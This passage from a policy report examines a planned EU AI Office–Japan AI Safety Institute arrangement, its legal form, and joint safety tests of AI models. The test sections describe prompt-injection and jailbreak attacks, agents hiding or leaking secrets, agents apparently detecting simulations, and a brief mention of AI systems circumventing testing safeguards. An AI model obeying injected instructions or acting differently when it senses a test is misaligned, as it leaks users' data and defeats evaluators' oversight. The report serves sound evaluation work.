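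The summary from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications gives no confidentiality rule for that arrangement. However, the day before, the ministry had signed a memorandum with Luxembourg that covers AI among other subjects and does contain one. The two sides can use the information they exchange only for the intended purpose, and neither can pass it to a third party without the other's written consent, which can be given by email. This is considerably stronger than the duty to give notice that Australia and Canada accepted, and it shows that a Japanese ministry is willing to accept a consent rule in a document that covers AI.

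An AI arrangement could take its subjects from the Singapore arrangement, and its working methods and a consent rule from the documents that Japanese authorities have signed. The part about enforcement would be harder to copy, because each of the EU-Japan platform arrangements connects two laws that authorities on both sides enforce, and J-AISI has no such law to enforce.

### Four ways of working together

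The AI Office and J-AISI already meet in the Network, so it is not obvious that they need a separate agreement. Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, a policy brief from the University of Oxford, considered a similar case, that of the AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They proposed that two bodies should decide how closely to cooperate on each activity separately, and suggested that other pairs could use the same framework. It has four levels:

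- **Collaboration:** people from both bodies work on a common problem together.
- **Coordination:** each body adapts its own work so that the results are compatible and the two avoid duplicating effort.
- **Communication:** they tell each other what they are doing, without expecting the other to change anything.
- **Separation:** they act independently, for instance because the information is sensitive or their priorities differ.

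The brief offers several levels of cooperation for most activities. In running evaluations, for example, the two bodies could collaborate by testing a model together after its release, coordinate by agreeing on who tests which system, or communicate by sharing tools. They would separately run any evaluations that depend on sensitive information or special access.

Thurnherr and colleagues did not assess the EU-Japan pair, so the following table is an inference from their conditions and from what is known about the AI Office and J-AISI.

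| Function | Most suitable level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developing tests and benchmarks | Collaboration | Much of the work needs no secret information, and each side has languages and expertise that the other lacks |
| Testing released models | Collaboration | Both can use a public model without asking the developer for special access |
| Testing unreleased models | Separation | The AI Office has legal powers, while J-AISI depends on the developer's consent |
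| Interpreting results | Coordination | They can agree how to report results, but the AI Office must reach its own legal conclusions |
| Monitoring risks and incidents | Communication | Their duties differ, and so may their definitions of an incident |
| Setting risk thresholds | Communication | The two governments may accept different levels of risk |
| Standards | Coordination | Compatible standards help both, but the EU also has to fit them to the AI Act |
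| Research and staff exchanges | Collaboration | They can choose subjects that are not sensitive |
| Audits and enforcement | Separation | Only the AI Office has requirements to enforce |

The case for collaboration is strongest in test development. Thurnherr and colleagues suggested that UK AISI might lead on new methods while the AI Office standardised tests and used them in regulation. J-AISI has different strengths, including its Japanese benchmarks and its projects in robotics and healthcare. It has also tested how well models write code for cyberattacks. 春夏冬 reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80 on a 16-point scale and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22. The AI Office could use tests like these because the providers it supervises must assess the risk of cyberattacks.

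When the brief appeared in March 2025, the AI Office had not yet carried out any technical evaluations and was still looking for a Lead Scientific Adviser. The brief therefore described joint testing as promising once the technical unit was in place. The Office has since appointed its adviser and built up its AI Safety unit, so lack of staff is now a weaker reason to wait, at least on the EU side.

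The hardest choice in the framework is how to interpret results together. At the level of collaboration, the brief's option is for the two bodies to "mutually recognise evaluation results", meaning each would accept the other's findings. This is ambitious for a regulator and an advisory body, because only the AI Office may have to defend its conclusions before the Court of Justice. Regular meetings to compare interpretations, which the brief puts under coordination, would be a more realistic start.

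For incidents, the brief recommends dependable channels for sharing reports, supported by a guide to how each side uses its terms. The guide would help because reported incidents might rise only because one side had counted more broadly. Reports that companies gave J-AISI in confidence would need more care. Anthropic and OpenAI both have memoranda with J-AISI and also face the Commission's questions about safety incidents. They might tell J-AISI less if it passed everything on to the Commission.

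### Pairs, the Network and a global body

The best argument for a bilateral agreement is that two governments can write terms to suit their own situation. The EU and Japan could agree exactly what J-AISI may pass to a regulator, and base a workplan on the languages and models that matter to them. The Network would struggle to write one set of rules for members with such different powers. A small group can also protect confidential information more easily. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that sharing sensitive information more widely than necessary gives attackers more places to look for it.

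But the Network's ten founding members could form 45 pairs, each with its own meetings, contact officials and workplan. A body as small as J-AISI cannot sustain many such partnerships. It is usually more efficient to settle general questions about how to test a model once, in the Network, which already runs joint testing exercises. Thurnherr and colleagues count time, talent and funding among the reasons to keep work separate, and a pair that merely repeated the Network's tests would waste all three.

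Governments use bilateral agreements to support the Network. The UK and Australia made this an explicit aim of their memorandum, and Singapore describes its arrangement with the EU in similar terms. Blablová and colleagues found that the EU also cooperates on AI with South Korea, Singapore and Canada through Digital Partnerships. All three countries, like Japan, belong to the Network. The Commission could limit the extra work by using much the same text with all four countries and negotiating only the parts that need to differ.

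On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a more ambitious proposal, an appeal to keep the most advanced AI models under human control. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites recent cases of AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and exploiting vulnerabilities. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined by the launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026).

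A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission were calling for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. By early November, about 30 countries had signed and Norway was urging the EU to focus on concrete results, according to *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (Teraz.sk, 2026).

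Mandatory testing would address J-AISI's lack of power over developers, which no EU-Japan arrangement can fix. An international body with real authority could also spare developers from repeating similar tests for different governments. If states were ready to create such a body soon, the case for bilateral arrangements would be much weaker.

The supporters have made a political appeal, but the body is still only a possibility, with no agreed powers or staff. It would also need tested methods and experienced evaluators, which bilateral partnerships and the Network can develop in the meantime. Canada has taken this approach. Prime Minister Mark Carney signed the appeal in September, and three weeks later Canada renewed its partnership with the UK.

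Two governments should be able to move faster than 30, but the EU and Japan have not. The Network has run several joint tests since the two first promised their arrangement. The longer they take, the more of the general testing work the Network will already have finished. Their own agreement would then be most useful for what the Network is least likely to provide: rules for sharing information between a regulator and an advisory body, staff exchanges, and tests that work as well in Japanese as in European languages.

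## Would the arrangement be legally binding?

The arrangement the EU and Japan are preparing will almost certainly be a written statement of intent that neither side could enforce. No text is public yet, so this is a prediction based on how both sides have drafted similar documents. They could put rules on sharing information or exchanging staff into a treaty, but they have shown no sign of wanting one. The legal form also determines who may sign the text and which other institutions see it beforehand.

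### How lawyers recognise a treaty

An international text is binding if the governments or organisations adopting it intend it to be. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is drafting guidance on how to tell. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) presents the first five conclusions on behalf of the Commission's drafting committee.

Governments can state whether they intend an arrangement to be legally binding. If they don't, lawyers infer their intention from the rest of the text and the circumstances, taken together. The document's title does not settle the question. Fife mentioned a maritime dispute between Somalia and Kenya in which the International Court of Justice treated a "memorandum of understanding" as a treaty.

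An express disclaimer usually settles whether an agreement is binding. Santalova's *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* reports the International Law Commission's wording, which says that a statement that an agreement is not binding is "normally sufficient" to identify the intention. The drafters added "normally" to the first proposal because other clauses, such as one that sets up a way to settle disputes, can contradict a disclaimer. Some members wanted a disclaimer to create a legal presumption. Others feared that this would leave governments free to write what looked like obligations and then disown them.

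EU officials try to avoid such contradictions. The European Union's *Reply to the questionnaire on the practice of States and international organisations* (2024) lists features to leave out of a non-binding text or keep to a minimum, including numbered articles, the term "the Parties", verbs such as "shall", "agree" and "commit", and clauses on termination or dispute settlement.

Legal caution of this kind might explain why EU and Japanese ministers changed "concluding" an AI arrangement to "signing" one in their 2026 statement. Fife's committee avoided the word "conclusion" for non-binding texts because it is central to the law of treaties. But the ministers also "committed" to many things elsewhere in the statement, so if lawyers did revise the wording, they did so inconsistently.

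### A disclaimer the EU and Japan have already used

The 2023 *Memorandum of Cooperation on submarine cables* between Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the European Commission gives a good idea of the legal clauses to expect. Paragraph 15 states that the memorandum creates no "legal obligations or rights on either side" under international or domestic law.

The reference to international law means that neither side could bring a legal claim against the other for failing to cooperate. The reference to domestic law is a precaution because, as Fife noted, an agreement with no force in international law can still have binding effects under a participant's own law. With both disclaimers, a company could not easily rely on the memorandum in a Japanese or European court either.

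Paragraph 15 also describes the cooperation as voluntary and rules out any financial implications. Paragraph 10 lists financial support among the possible joint actions, "subject to the availability of resources". These are consistent because either side may later decide to spend money, but the memorandum does not oblige it to. If an AI arrangement used the same terms, the EU AI Office and J-AISI would each need to fund joint tests from their existing budgets or through a separate decision.

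The rest of the memorandum is consistent with the disclaimer. It refers to "the sides" instead of "the Parties" and describes what they "intend to" or "could" do. Paragraph 16 is a termination clause in softer language, with no notice period. Under it, the cooperation may continue until both sides confirm that they have met the objectives or one side stops taking part.

The *Japan-EU Digital Partnership*, the 2022 document under which the ministers meet, has the same exit clause and states twice that it creates no legal obligations. The AI arrangement would fall within this non-binding framework, so it would be surprising if it were binding.

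### What the Commission may sign

The European Commission negotiates with foreign governments for the EU, but three judgments of the EU's Court of Justice limit when it can sign what it has negotiated.

In the first, Case C-327/91, France challenged an agreement that the Commission and the US government had made on 23 September 1991 to coordinate how they applied their competition laws. According to Vanhamme's *Case C-327/91, French Republic v. Commission of the European Communities* (1994), this meant consulting each other, exchanging information and giving notice of measures. The Commission defended the agreement as merely administrative.

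The Court ruled for France in August 1994, holding in *France v Commission* that the Commission's powers over competition inside the Community did not allow it to conclude an international agreement on the subject. The Independent reported the next day that officials were fairly confident of reviving the deal.

By the same reasoning, the AI Act's powers over model providers do not entitle the Commission to make a binding agreement with Japan on the EU's behalf. A text can be a treaty even if its subject is modest and technical. The 1991 agreement was a treaty, and it covered much the same routine cooperation as the non-binding arrangement that the Commission's departments signed with the Japan Fair Trade Commission in 2025.

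In the next case, C-233/02, France challenged guidelines on regulatory cooperation and transparency that Commission departments had drawn up with their American counterparts. France argued that the guidelines were a binding agreement, and that only the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, could conclude one (Alber (2003), *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Alber*). The Court dismissed the action in March 2004. According to Agence Europe's *France's appeal against Commission decision on "guidelines"* (2004), it found that the guidelines were not binding and that their text showed what the two sides intended.

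The third case, C-660/13, showed that the Commission could not sign just any non-binding document. Switzerland had contributed money to poorer EU members since 2006 under a non-binding memorandum, which the Council and the Commission had both signed. When Croatia joined the EU, the Commission negotiated an addendum under which Switzerland would offer Croatia 45 million Swiss francs over five years. In November 2013, two members of the Commission signed it for the Union without waiting for the Council's approval.

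In *Council v Commission* (2016), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, everyone involved accepted that the disputed addendum was non-binding and disagreed only about who could authorise its signature. The Commission argued that the Council had already set the policy when it asked for negotiations. The Court rejected this argument. It held that deciding to sign even a non-binding agreement requires judging whether the actual text serves the Union's interests, which nobody can do until negotiations have produced that text. The Court considered this judgement to be policy-making, which belongs to the Council.

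The Court annulled the Commission's decision but, to avoid damaging relations with Switzerland, kept its effects in place until a new decision replaced it. A similar mistake over the AI arrangement would probably not stop the cooperation, though it would embarrass the Commission.

### The two steps in the Council

After the 2016 judgment, the Council's lawyers advised that the Council must first authorise the opening of negotiations with a particular partner on particular subjects, and then authorise the signature of the result, according to the Council of the European Union's *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2016). The following year, the secretariats of the Council, the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service agreed on the paperwork, as described in the Council of the European Union's *Follow up to Judgment in Case C-660/13* (2017).

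The draft statement for the EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council meeting of May 2026 went through the procedure. The Council's secretariat marked its covering note of 17 April "NBI 2nd step", where NBI stands for non-binding instrument and the second step is presumably approval of the final text. The note went to the member states' delegations 18 days before the meeting.

That step concerned the ministers' statement, in which the two sides only reaffirmed that they would sign an AI arrangement. It would not have covered the arrangement itself, so the Council will have to approve that text separately if the Commission signs it on behalf of the EU.

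### A signature for the Union or for a department

The Commission may be able to avoid the Council procedure by signing an administrative arrangement. The European Union distinguishes these arrangements from non-binding instruments, which are signed on behalf of the Union after the Council endorses them. Administrative arrangements deal with matters within an institution's own administrative autonomy, and a commissioner or senior official signs them for the Commission or one of its departments.

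The cable memorandum is of the first kind, since Thierry Breton, then a commissioner, signed it for the Commission "on behalf of the European Union". The AI arrangement with Singapore and the platform arrangement with Japan look like the second kind, since Roberto Viola signed both as Director-General of DG CONNECT. Titles are a poor guide here too, because the one with Japan is called a "Cooperation Arrangement" and the similar one with Singapore an "Administrative Arrangement".

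Lawyers for the Council of the European Union read the judgment differently in their 2016 advice, arguing that it covers every non-binding instrument whose content involves the Union, even one presented as the work of a single department. On that view, a Director-General's signature would not remove the need to go to the Council. The EU's 2024 account still treats administrative arrangements as a separate category, so the practical test is probably what the text covers.

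An arrangement limited to comparing test methods and naming contact officials would easily count as a department's own administrative business. One that aligned EU policy with Japan's, or set priorities for research funding, would be harder to describe as administrative. The ministers' latest wording covers AI research and innovation as well as safety, so the Council is more likely to be involved than it would have been in an agreement limited to testing.

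### Treaties and other documents in Japan

Japan has two kinds of treaty, and both are binding. Some need the approval of the Diet, the national parliament, under principles that Foreign Minister Masayoshi Ohira set out in 1974. According to Japan's *Reply to the questionnaire on “Treaties not requiring parliamentary approval* (2026), the Diet must approve a treaty if Japan:

- has to pass, change or keep a law in order to carry it out
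- takes on financial obligations beyond the budgets the Diet approves
- must ratify it because it is politically important and sets out basic relations between countries

The Cabinet can approve any other treaty by itself. These executive agreements, which Japan calls "administrative agreements", have to stay within existing laws, treaties and budgets.

The Japanese term is easy to confuse with the EU's "administrative arrangement", which is *not* binding. The name "Cooperation Arrangement" avoids this confusion, although there is no evidence that the ministers chose it for that reason.

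A non-binding document is neither kind of treaty, so it needs neither procedure. Under the Ohira principles, however, a more ambitious agreement could need the Diet's approval. If Japan promised the EU that J-AISI could compel Tokyo developers to hand over their models, Japan would need a new law, and therefore the Diet's approval. A binding treaty on mutual recognition of audits might need it for the same reason.

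| Type of text | Binding | Approval | Parliament's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU international agreement | Yes | Council | Consent or consultation in most cases |
| EU non-binding instrument | No | Council, before the Commission signs | None |
| EU administrative arrangement | No | Commission or the department concerned | None |
| Japanese treaty approved by the Diet | Yes | Cabinet and Diet | Approval |
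| Japanese administrative agreement | Yes | Cabinet | None |
| Japanese non-binding document | No | No treaty procedure | None required |

### Who could sign for J-AISI?

J-AISI could not sign a treaty, because only the Foreign Ministry can conclude one. More bodies can sign a non-binding document. The International Law Commission's draft covers non-binding agreements made by a state's "agencies or instrumentalities", and Fife noted that many countries have no internal rules on which of their lower-level bodies may make such agreements.

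J-AISI's memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI are agreements with companies, so they provide little evidence of whether it has the authority to deal with a foreign government. The text might also need approval or a signature from the management of its parent agency, the IPA, or from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which oversees the IPA.

Rank may help determine who signs for Japan. Breton's counterpart on the cable memorandum was a minister, and Viola's counterpart on the platform arrangement was a vice-minister, so the head of J-AISI would be an unusually junior counterpart for either. The text could still name J-AISI as the body that does the technical work.

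### What follows if it is not binding

No court could order J-AISI to run a test it had planned with the AI Office, or order the AI Office to send its results to Tokyo. The United Kingdom and Rwanda began their asylum partnership with a non-binding memorandum in 2022 and replaced it with a binding treaty in December 2023, according to Aceris Law. The treaty required them to make financial arrangements, and their later dispute went to arbitration. Under a non-binding arrangement, the EU and Japan could not go to arbitration and would have to settle disagreements by talking.

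The Court of Justice could still play a small part because, as the Swiss case shows, it can annul the Commission's decision to sign a non-binding text if the Council should have approved it. That ensures the right EU institution decides, but it would not help the EU or Japan make the other cooperate.

The arrangement could not override the law on either side. The AI Office would remain bound by the AI Act's confidentiality rules, whatever it had told J-AISI to expect. A developer in Tokyo could still refuse J-AISI access to a model, and the Commission would still have to make its own compliance decisions.

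Either side could leave the arrangement, immediately if the two copied the cable memorandum, or after six months' notice if they followed Australia and Canada's memorandum on AI safety. A notice period would be useful during a joint test, and the EU and Japan could include one as an expectation without turning the document into a treaty.

Non-binding texts can have indirect legal effects. Santalova reports that members of the International Law Commission discussed their use in interpreting treaties and as a step towards new ones. They were more cautious about estoppel, the principle that can stop a state from going back on a position others have relied on. A technical arrangement between the AI Office and J-AISI is unlikely to raise such questions, at least if it contains the usual disclaimer.

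### What it could still do

A non-binding arrangement can give officials a reason to work together and a routine for doing it. The EU-Japan Digital Partnership has no legal force, yet ministers meet under it every year, and the Digital Agency and DG CONNECT provide an informal secretariat. By the time of the April 2026 draft, the two sides had also exchanged students' academic records through digital identity wallets in a pilot project under a separate memorandum.

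Other results are more mixed. A working group on undersea cables has met to discuss security and possible Arctic routes, but the Arctic projects were still only "working towards" a connection, and ministers acknowledged that the projects might need public money at first. The two sides also have an early warning mechanism for semiconductor supply disruptions. In 2026 they decided to make it more practical by widening the administrative arrangement behind it, which suggests that the first version had not done enough. Documents like these seem to work well for starting talks and pilots between officials, but large projects also need money and political backing.

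The AI Office and J-AISI mostly need to talk and run pilots. Their arrangement could name a contact official on each side, set dates for technical meetings and fix a common format for test results. It could also set out how quickly each should answer a request, and which of them approaches the developer when both want to test the same model. Ignoring a request would not be illegal, but the official responsible would probably have to explain the lack of a response at the next meeting.

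Written routines would also help when staff leave. Many of the AI Office's new enforcement posts will be temporary, and a small institute such as J-AISI can lose a working relationship when one person leaves.

### Who checks documents like this?

Legal scholars have worried for some time about how often the EU uses non-binding texts. Garcia Andrade (2016) described such texts as increasingly common in the EU's external relations and asked which institution should control them. In *On Conferral, Institutional Balance and Non-binding International Agreements*, Verellen (2016) assessed the Swiss judgment in terms of accountability.

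The judgment strengthened the Council's control but not the European Parliament's. The Parliament must approve most EU treaties or at least give an opinion on them, but it has no role in the procedure for non-binding instruments. If a Director-General signs only for a department, the Council may not be involved either. In Japan, the government publishes both kinds of treaty in the official gazette, but publication of non-binding documents is not guaranteed. An arrangement between DG CONNECT and a Japanese ministry could therefore be used without either parliament seeing it.

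The European Union is concerned that non-binding instruments may multiply without serving "specific tangible external action goals". It keeps no statistics on how many it signs, so it is difficult for outsiders to judge whether this is happening.

Governments reply that non-binding texts are useful because they are quick to agree and easy to change. Officials can agree on how to test this year's models without waiting for a parliament to ratify the method, and can revise the plan when the models change. Many states told the International Law Commission that they did not want its work to make such agreements more rigid. Oyarzabal (2024), a member of the Commission, warned against creating rules for these agreements that mirrored the law of treaties. A document that cannot alter anyone's legal rights also contains less to scrutinise.

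These are good reasons not to require parliamentary approval for an arrangement on testing methods. Speed is a weaker reason here, since the EU and Japan have taken more than two and a half years without producing a signed text. None of the reasons justifies secrecy. The full texts of the cable memorandum and the Digital Partnership are public, with no obvious harm to either.

Non-binding instruments and administrative arrangements fall under the EU's rules on access to documents, so anyone in the EU could request the AI arrangement once it exists. The Commission could refuse under one of the exceptions, as Ofcom did under British law when asked for its own arrangement with the Commission. Publishing the text on the day of signature would be simpler, and it would let developers see what the two bodies intend to do with information that companies give them in confidence.

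## How does a joint test work, and what have joint tests found?

In a joint test, two or more institutes test the same AI model under a shared plan and compare their results. The Network has published three joint tests, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and the European Commission and J-AISI both took part in the last two. These three tests are the best evidence of what a joint EU-Japan test would involve.

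The models are now old, and their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the lessons about method remain more useful. Institutes that believed they were running the same test sometimes got clearly different results, often for mundane reasons such as a limit on answer length.

### From plan to published results

The exercises differed in detail but followed much the same sequence:

1. The institutes decide which risk they want to study and choose a model. Most of the Network's test models have been open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them.
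2. They pick the tasks, usually from public benchmarks, and agree on what counts as an acceptable response.
3. They fix the settings. These include the wording of the instructions, the tools the model can use and the number of attempts. They also set a limit on tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and a "temperature", which controls how random its output is.
4. They translate the tasks. Software often produces a first draft, which native speakers correct.
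5. They run a small trial, repair what breaks and then run the full test. One institute can run everything, or several can run it in parallel to see whether they get the same result.
6. Another AI model, called the judge, grades the responses. People grade them too and count how often they disagree with the judge.
7. The institutes compare results. If these differ, they exchange code and logs (the records of what the model received and produced) and look for the cause.
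8. They publish the method, the results and the limitations, usually without revealing which model got which score.

### The pilot of November 2024

The US, UK and Singapore institutes ran the pilot in the weeks before the Network's first meeting. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) credits other members with input but names no specific task for the EU or Japan.

The three institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on public benchmarks. These included GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension test that includes questions the text does not answer. Both were probably too easy to separate good models from very good ones, but the institutes mainly wanted to learn how to run a test together.

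On GSM8K, all three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore measured an accuracy of 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. Their experts, who met every week, then shared code and read the logs together. They found that the institutes had used different token limits and different methods to extract the final answer from the model's text. After they resolved those differences, Singapore's figure for the same model rose to 96.2%.

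The gap on SQuAD2.0 was wider, and it wasn't caused by a bug. On a 100-point measure of how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones, the UK got 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the US 82.7. The US team had spent more time refining its instructions and had asked the model to reason before answering, while the other two gave basic instructions. All three scores were valid, but they measured slightly different things. The UK score showed roughly what the model did with a plain request, while the US score was closer to what it could do with help, which is usually what a regulator worried about dangerous abilities would want to know.

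The US institute also tested the model in 14 languages and found that it did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, the worked examples were all in English, which may have hurt the model's performance in the other languages. Members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests, and they made languages the subject of the next exercise.

### Ten languages in February 2025

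Singapore and Japan led the multilingual part of this exercise, and the UK led a smaller part on cybersecurity, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the multilingual part. It covers two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and ten languages ranging from English and French to Telugu and Kiswahili.

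The full set contained 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts, though they translated only part of the set into some languages. J-AISI translated AnswerCarefully, a safety dataset from Japan's National Institute of Informatics, and put the two English datasets into Japanese. Singapore ran the tests in every language. J-AISI then repeated the Japanese tests and Australia repeated the Mandarin tests, each on its own system, to check whether the computing set-up affected the results.

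On average, human graders found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaking. For privacy, however, they were weaker in English than in several other languages.

J-AISI found a much larger gap for prompt injection, an attack that inserts malicious instructions into the text a model receives. The attacks succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English against one model, and 33% and 23% against the other. A developer testing only in English would have underestimated this weakness.

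The comparison between machine and human grading is more useful today than any of these scores. J-AISI's graders looked at 400 Japanese responses from one model and found 81 unacceptable. The machine judge missed 40 of those, and it missed 19 of the 30 unacceptable responses from the other model. It never rejected a response that the human graders accepted, so only its rejections were reliable. Used alone, it would have put the first model's failure rate at about 10%, compared with 20% from the human graders.

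The most common mistake was to accept a response that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The French team also found a case in which a model, instructed to keep the password "Delta012" secret, refused to reveal it but said that the password was not "Delta012". The judge counted this as a successful defence, even though the response contained the password.

Across all the prompts, the judge and the human graders disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese responses, the highest rate of any language. The human grades had weaknesses too. J-AISI pointed out that graders could see which model had written a response and how the judge had graded it, and that either might have influenced their grades. Most languages had few graders, and the published results came from a single run in each language.

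In the cybersecurity part, the UK tested Mistral Large on a French benchmark of 13,000 prompts and on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. The model had ten attempts at each. Japan and South Korea translated material, the European Commission helped analyse the results, and Japan compared performance in Japanese and English. The members had agreed on prompts and testing software at the start, which made the review faster than in the pilot.

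### Agents in July 2025

The third exercise tested AI agents, which are models that plan and use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a task. The Network released the results at a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the full report. J-AISI worked on the strand about fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the AI Office worked on the other, about cybersecurity.

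#### Fraud and leaks

Singapore led this strand, in which two agents each attempted 156 tasks in nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as creating a fake identity. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. In a third group, the request was innocent but easy to mishandle. For example, a user might ask the agent to post some messages from a file without realising that one of them contained a password. The tools were simulated, so the agents could not do real damage.

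J-AISI translated the instructions, tasks and tools into Japanese and graded the Japanese results. With Australia and South Korea, it also checked Singapore's grading of the English results.

The larger agent passed about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. These rates are much lower than those for conversation in February, although the models and tasks were different. They also combine safety with competence, because an agent failed a harmless task if it refused or could not use the tools. Canada's team noticed that agents sometimes did less harm in Farsi than in English because they were worse at using the tools. The team expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A good score in Japanese could likewise result from poor tool use.

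This time two models acted as judges. They disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time on average, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. A simple correction would not fix this, because in J-AISI's results one judge was too lenient on one kind of task and far too strict on another. On openly malicious tasks in Japanese, that judge passed an agent 58% of the time, while people passed it 44% of the time. On leak tasks with a hidden instruction, the judge passed the same agent only 28% of the time, compared with 76% for people.

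Singapore kept the judges' decisions off the main grading sheet, which addressed part of J-AISI's earlier concern. The test still had only 156 tasks, so a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks, and each result came from a single run. Some agents also seemed to detect that they were in a simulation, so they might have behaved differently with real tools.

#### Cybersecurity

UK AISI, the AI Office and Australia ran this strand on two open-weight models, labelled E and F. They used Cybench again, together with InterCode, a set of 79 easier hacking tasks. They began with the same settings, including ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each institute then changed particular settings to see what difference each change made.

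The choice of benchmark affected the results far more than any setting. In one set of runs, Model E solved about 68% of InterCode tasks and 11% of Cybench tasks, and Model F solved about 57% and 8%. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Running more attempts per task made the results more certain, but the improvement levelled off after about five. An institute with a tight budget could therefore have saved a lot of computing time by keeping the lower token limit and stopping at about five attempts, though a more capable model might make better use of a higher limit.

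Seah and colleagues contradict themselves about the effect of temperature. Their statistical analysis found that Model E did worse at higher temperatures while Model F did not, but their list of key findings reverses the two models. UK AISI repeats the list's version. The detailed results support the analysis, so the list is probably wrong. Either way, the practical advice is to find suitable settings for each model before the full test.

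Some failures came from the test itself. A search of the InterCode logs found signs of a faulty test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. In one task, the instructions referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was actually named "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A better agent might have worked around such problems, but a low score could still have made these models look less capable of hacking than they were, which is a dangerous error in a safety test.

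### Who did what

| Exercise | Models | Size | AI Office or Commission | J-AISI or Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Three benchmarks | No specific task named | No specific task named |
| Languages, February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | The EU took part; no specific task named | Co-led; translated, ran and graded tests |
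| Cybersecurity, February 2025 | Mistral Large | 40 challenges and 13,000 prompts | Helped with analysis | Translated; compared Japanese with English |
| Fraud and leaks, July 2025 | Two unnamed agents | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | No specific task named | Translated and graded; checked English grades |
| Cybersecurity, July 2025 | Two unnamed open-weight models | 119 tasks, ten attempts each | Ran tests and analysed logs | No specific task named |

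The two bodies have contributed to the same exercises but mostly worked on different parts. Their work overlapped most in the cybersecurity tests of February 2025, when both studied the results. J-AISI's documented experience is mainly in translation and human grading, and the AI Office's is in running agents and analysing their logs. A test of agents in Japanese and a European language would need both kinds of experience.

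### When is a gap more than chance?

Two institutes will rarely get exactly the same score, even if they do everything right. They first need to know whether the difference between their scores is larger than chance would produce. The following example is invented.

Institute A and Institute B each draw 200 different tasks from the same large pool and give them to the same model. The model fails 80 tasks at Institute A, or 40%, and 96 at Institute B, or 48%. This gap doesn't establish that Institute B has the harder test or the stricter graders, because it could be due to chance in which tasks each institute drew.

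The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance if the institutes repeated the exercise with new tasks. For two independent samples, it is:

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 200 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 200) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the 8-point gap, so it runs from about −2 to 18 points. Because that range includes zero, the institutes can't rule out chance, but they also can't rule out a real gap of 15 points.

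Each institute would need about 600 tasks, three times as many, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 8 points. Evaluators should do this calculation, called a power analysis, before the test, while they can still change the number of tasks.

Giving both institutes the same 200 tasks is often cheaper. Suppose that 76 tasks fail at both institutes, 4 only at Institute A and 20 only at Institute B. The failure rates are still 40% and 48%, but the institutes can now compare results task by task. The standard error of the difference falls to about 2.4 points and the interval runs from about 3 to 13 points, so chance is no longer a good explanation for the difference. The gain in precision depends on how often the institutes get the same result on a task.

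J-AISI found a gap of 37 percentage points between Japanese and English prompt injection results against one model. By the same arithmetic, the standard error with 251 prompts in each language is about 4 points, so the gap was almost certainly not due to chance. On AnswerCarefully, the same model gave acceptable responses to 44 of 48 prompts in Japanese (91.7%) and 43 of 48 in English (89.6%), a difference of one response. J-AISI rightly said that it would need more prompts to draw a firm conclusion.

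### Where real gaps come from

Once the institutes know that a gap in results is unlikely to be due to chance, they have to look for its cause. The model may behave differently in another language. Vij and colleagues found that more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the responses, and the rest from how people had graded them. But several features of a test can also create a gap.

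A translated prompt can stop testing what it was meant to test when it is used in another country. Canada's team evaluated the Cantonese responses in a Canadian context, where the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* had already expired, so a request to copy it no longer tested piracy. In tests of agents, the translated task must also match its tools. In one Hindi task, an agent failed because it translated some names into English and the tool could not find them, while another agent left the names in Hindi and succeeded.

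The pilot showed that different instructions and token limits can affect test results, and temperature can matter too. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15 on InterCode, Model E tried more than twice as many different actions, but its average score fell by 39%. The hosting service can also affect a model's performance, so two institutes that use different providers may not be testing quite the same thing.

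**Tools.** A simulated version of GitHub, a website where programmers share code, did not accept a common way of searching the real site, so agents kept trying it and failed. If two institutes each wrote their own simulations, their scores could easily differ for reasons unrelated to safety.

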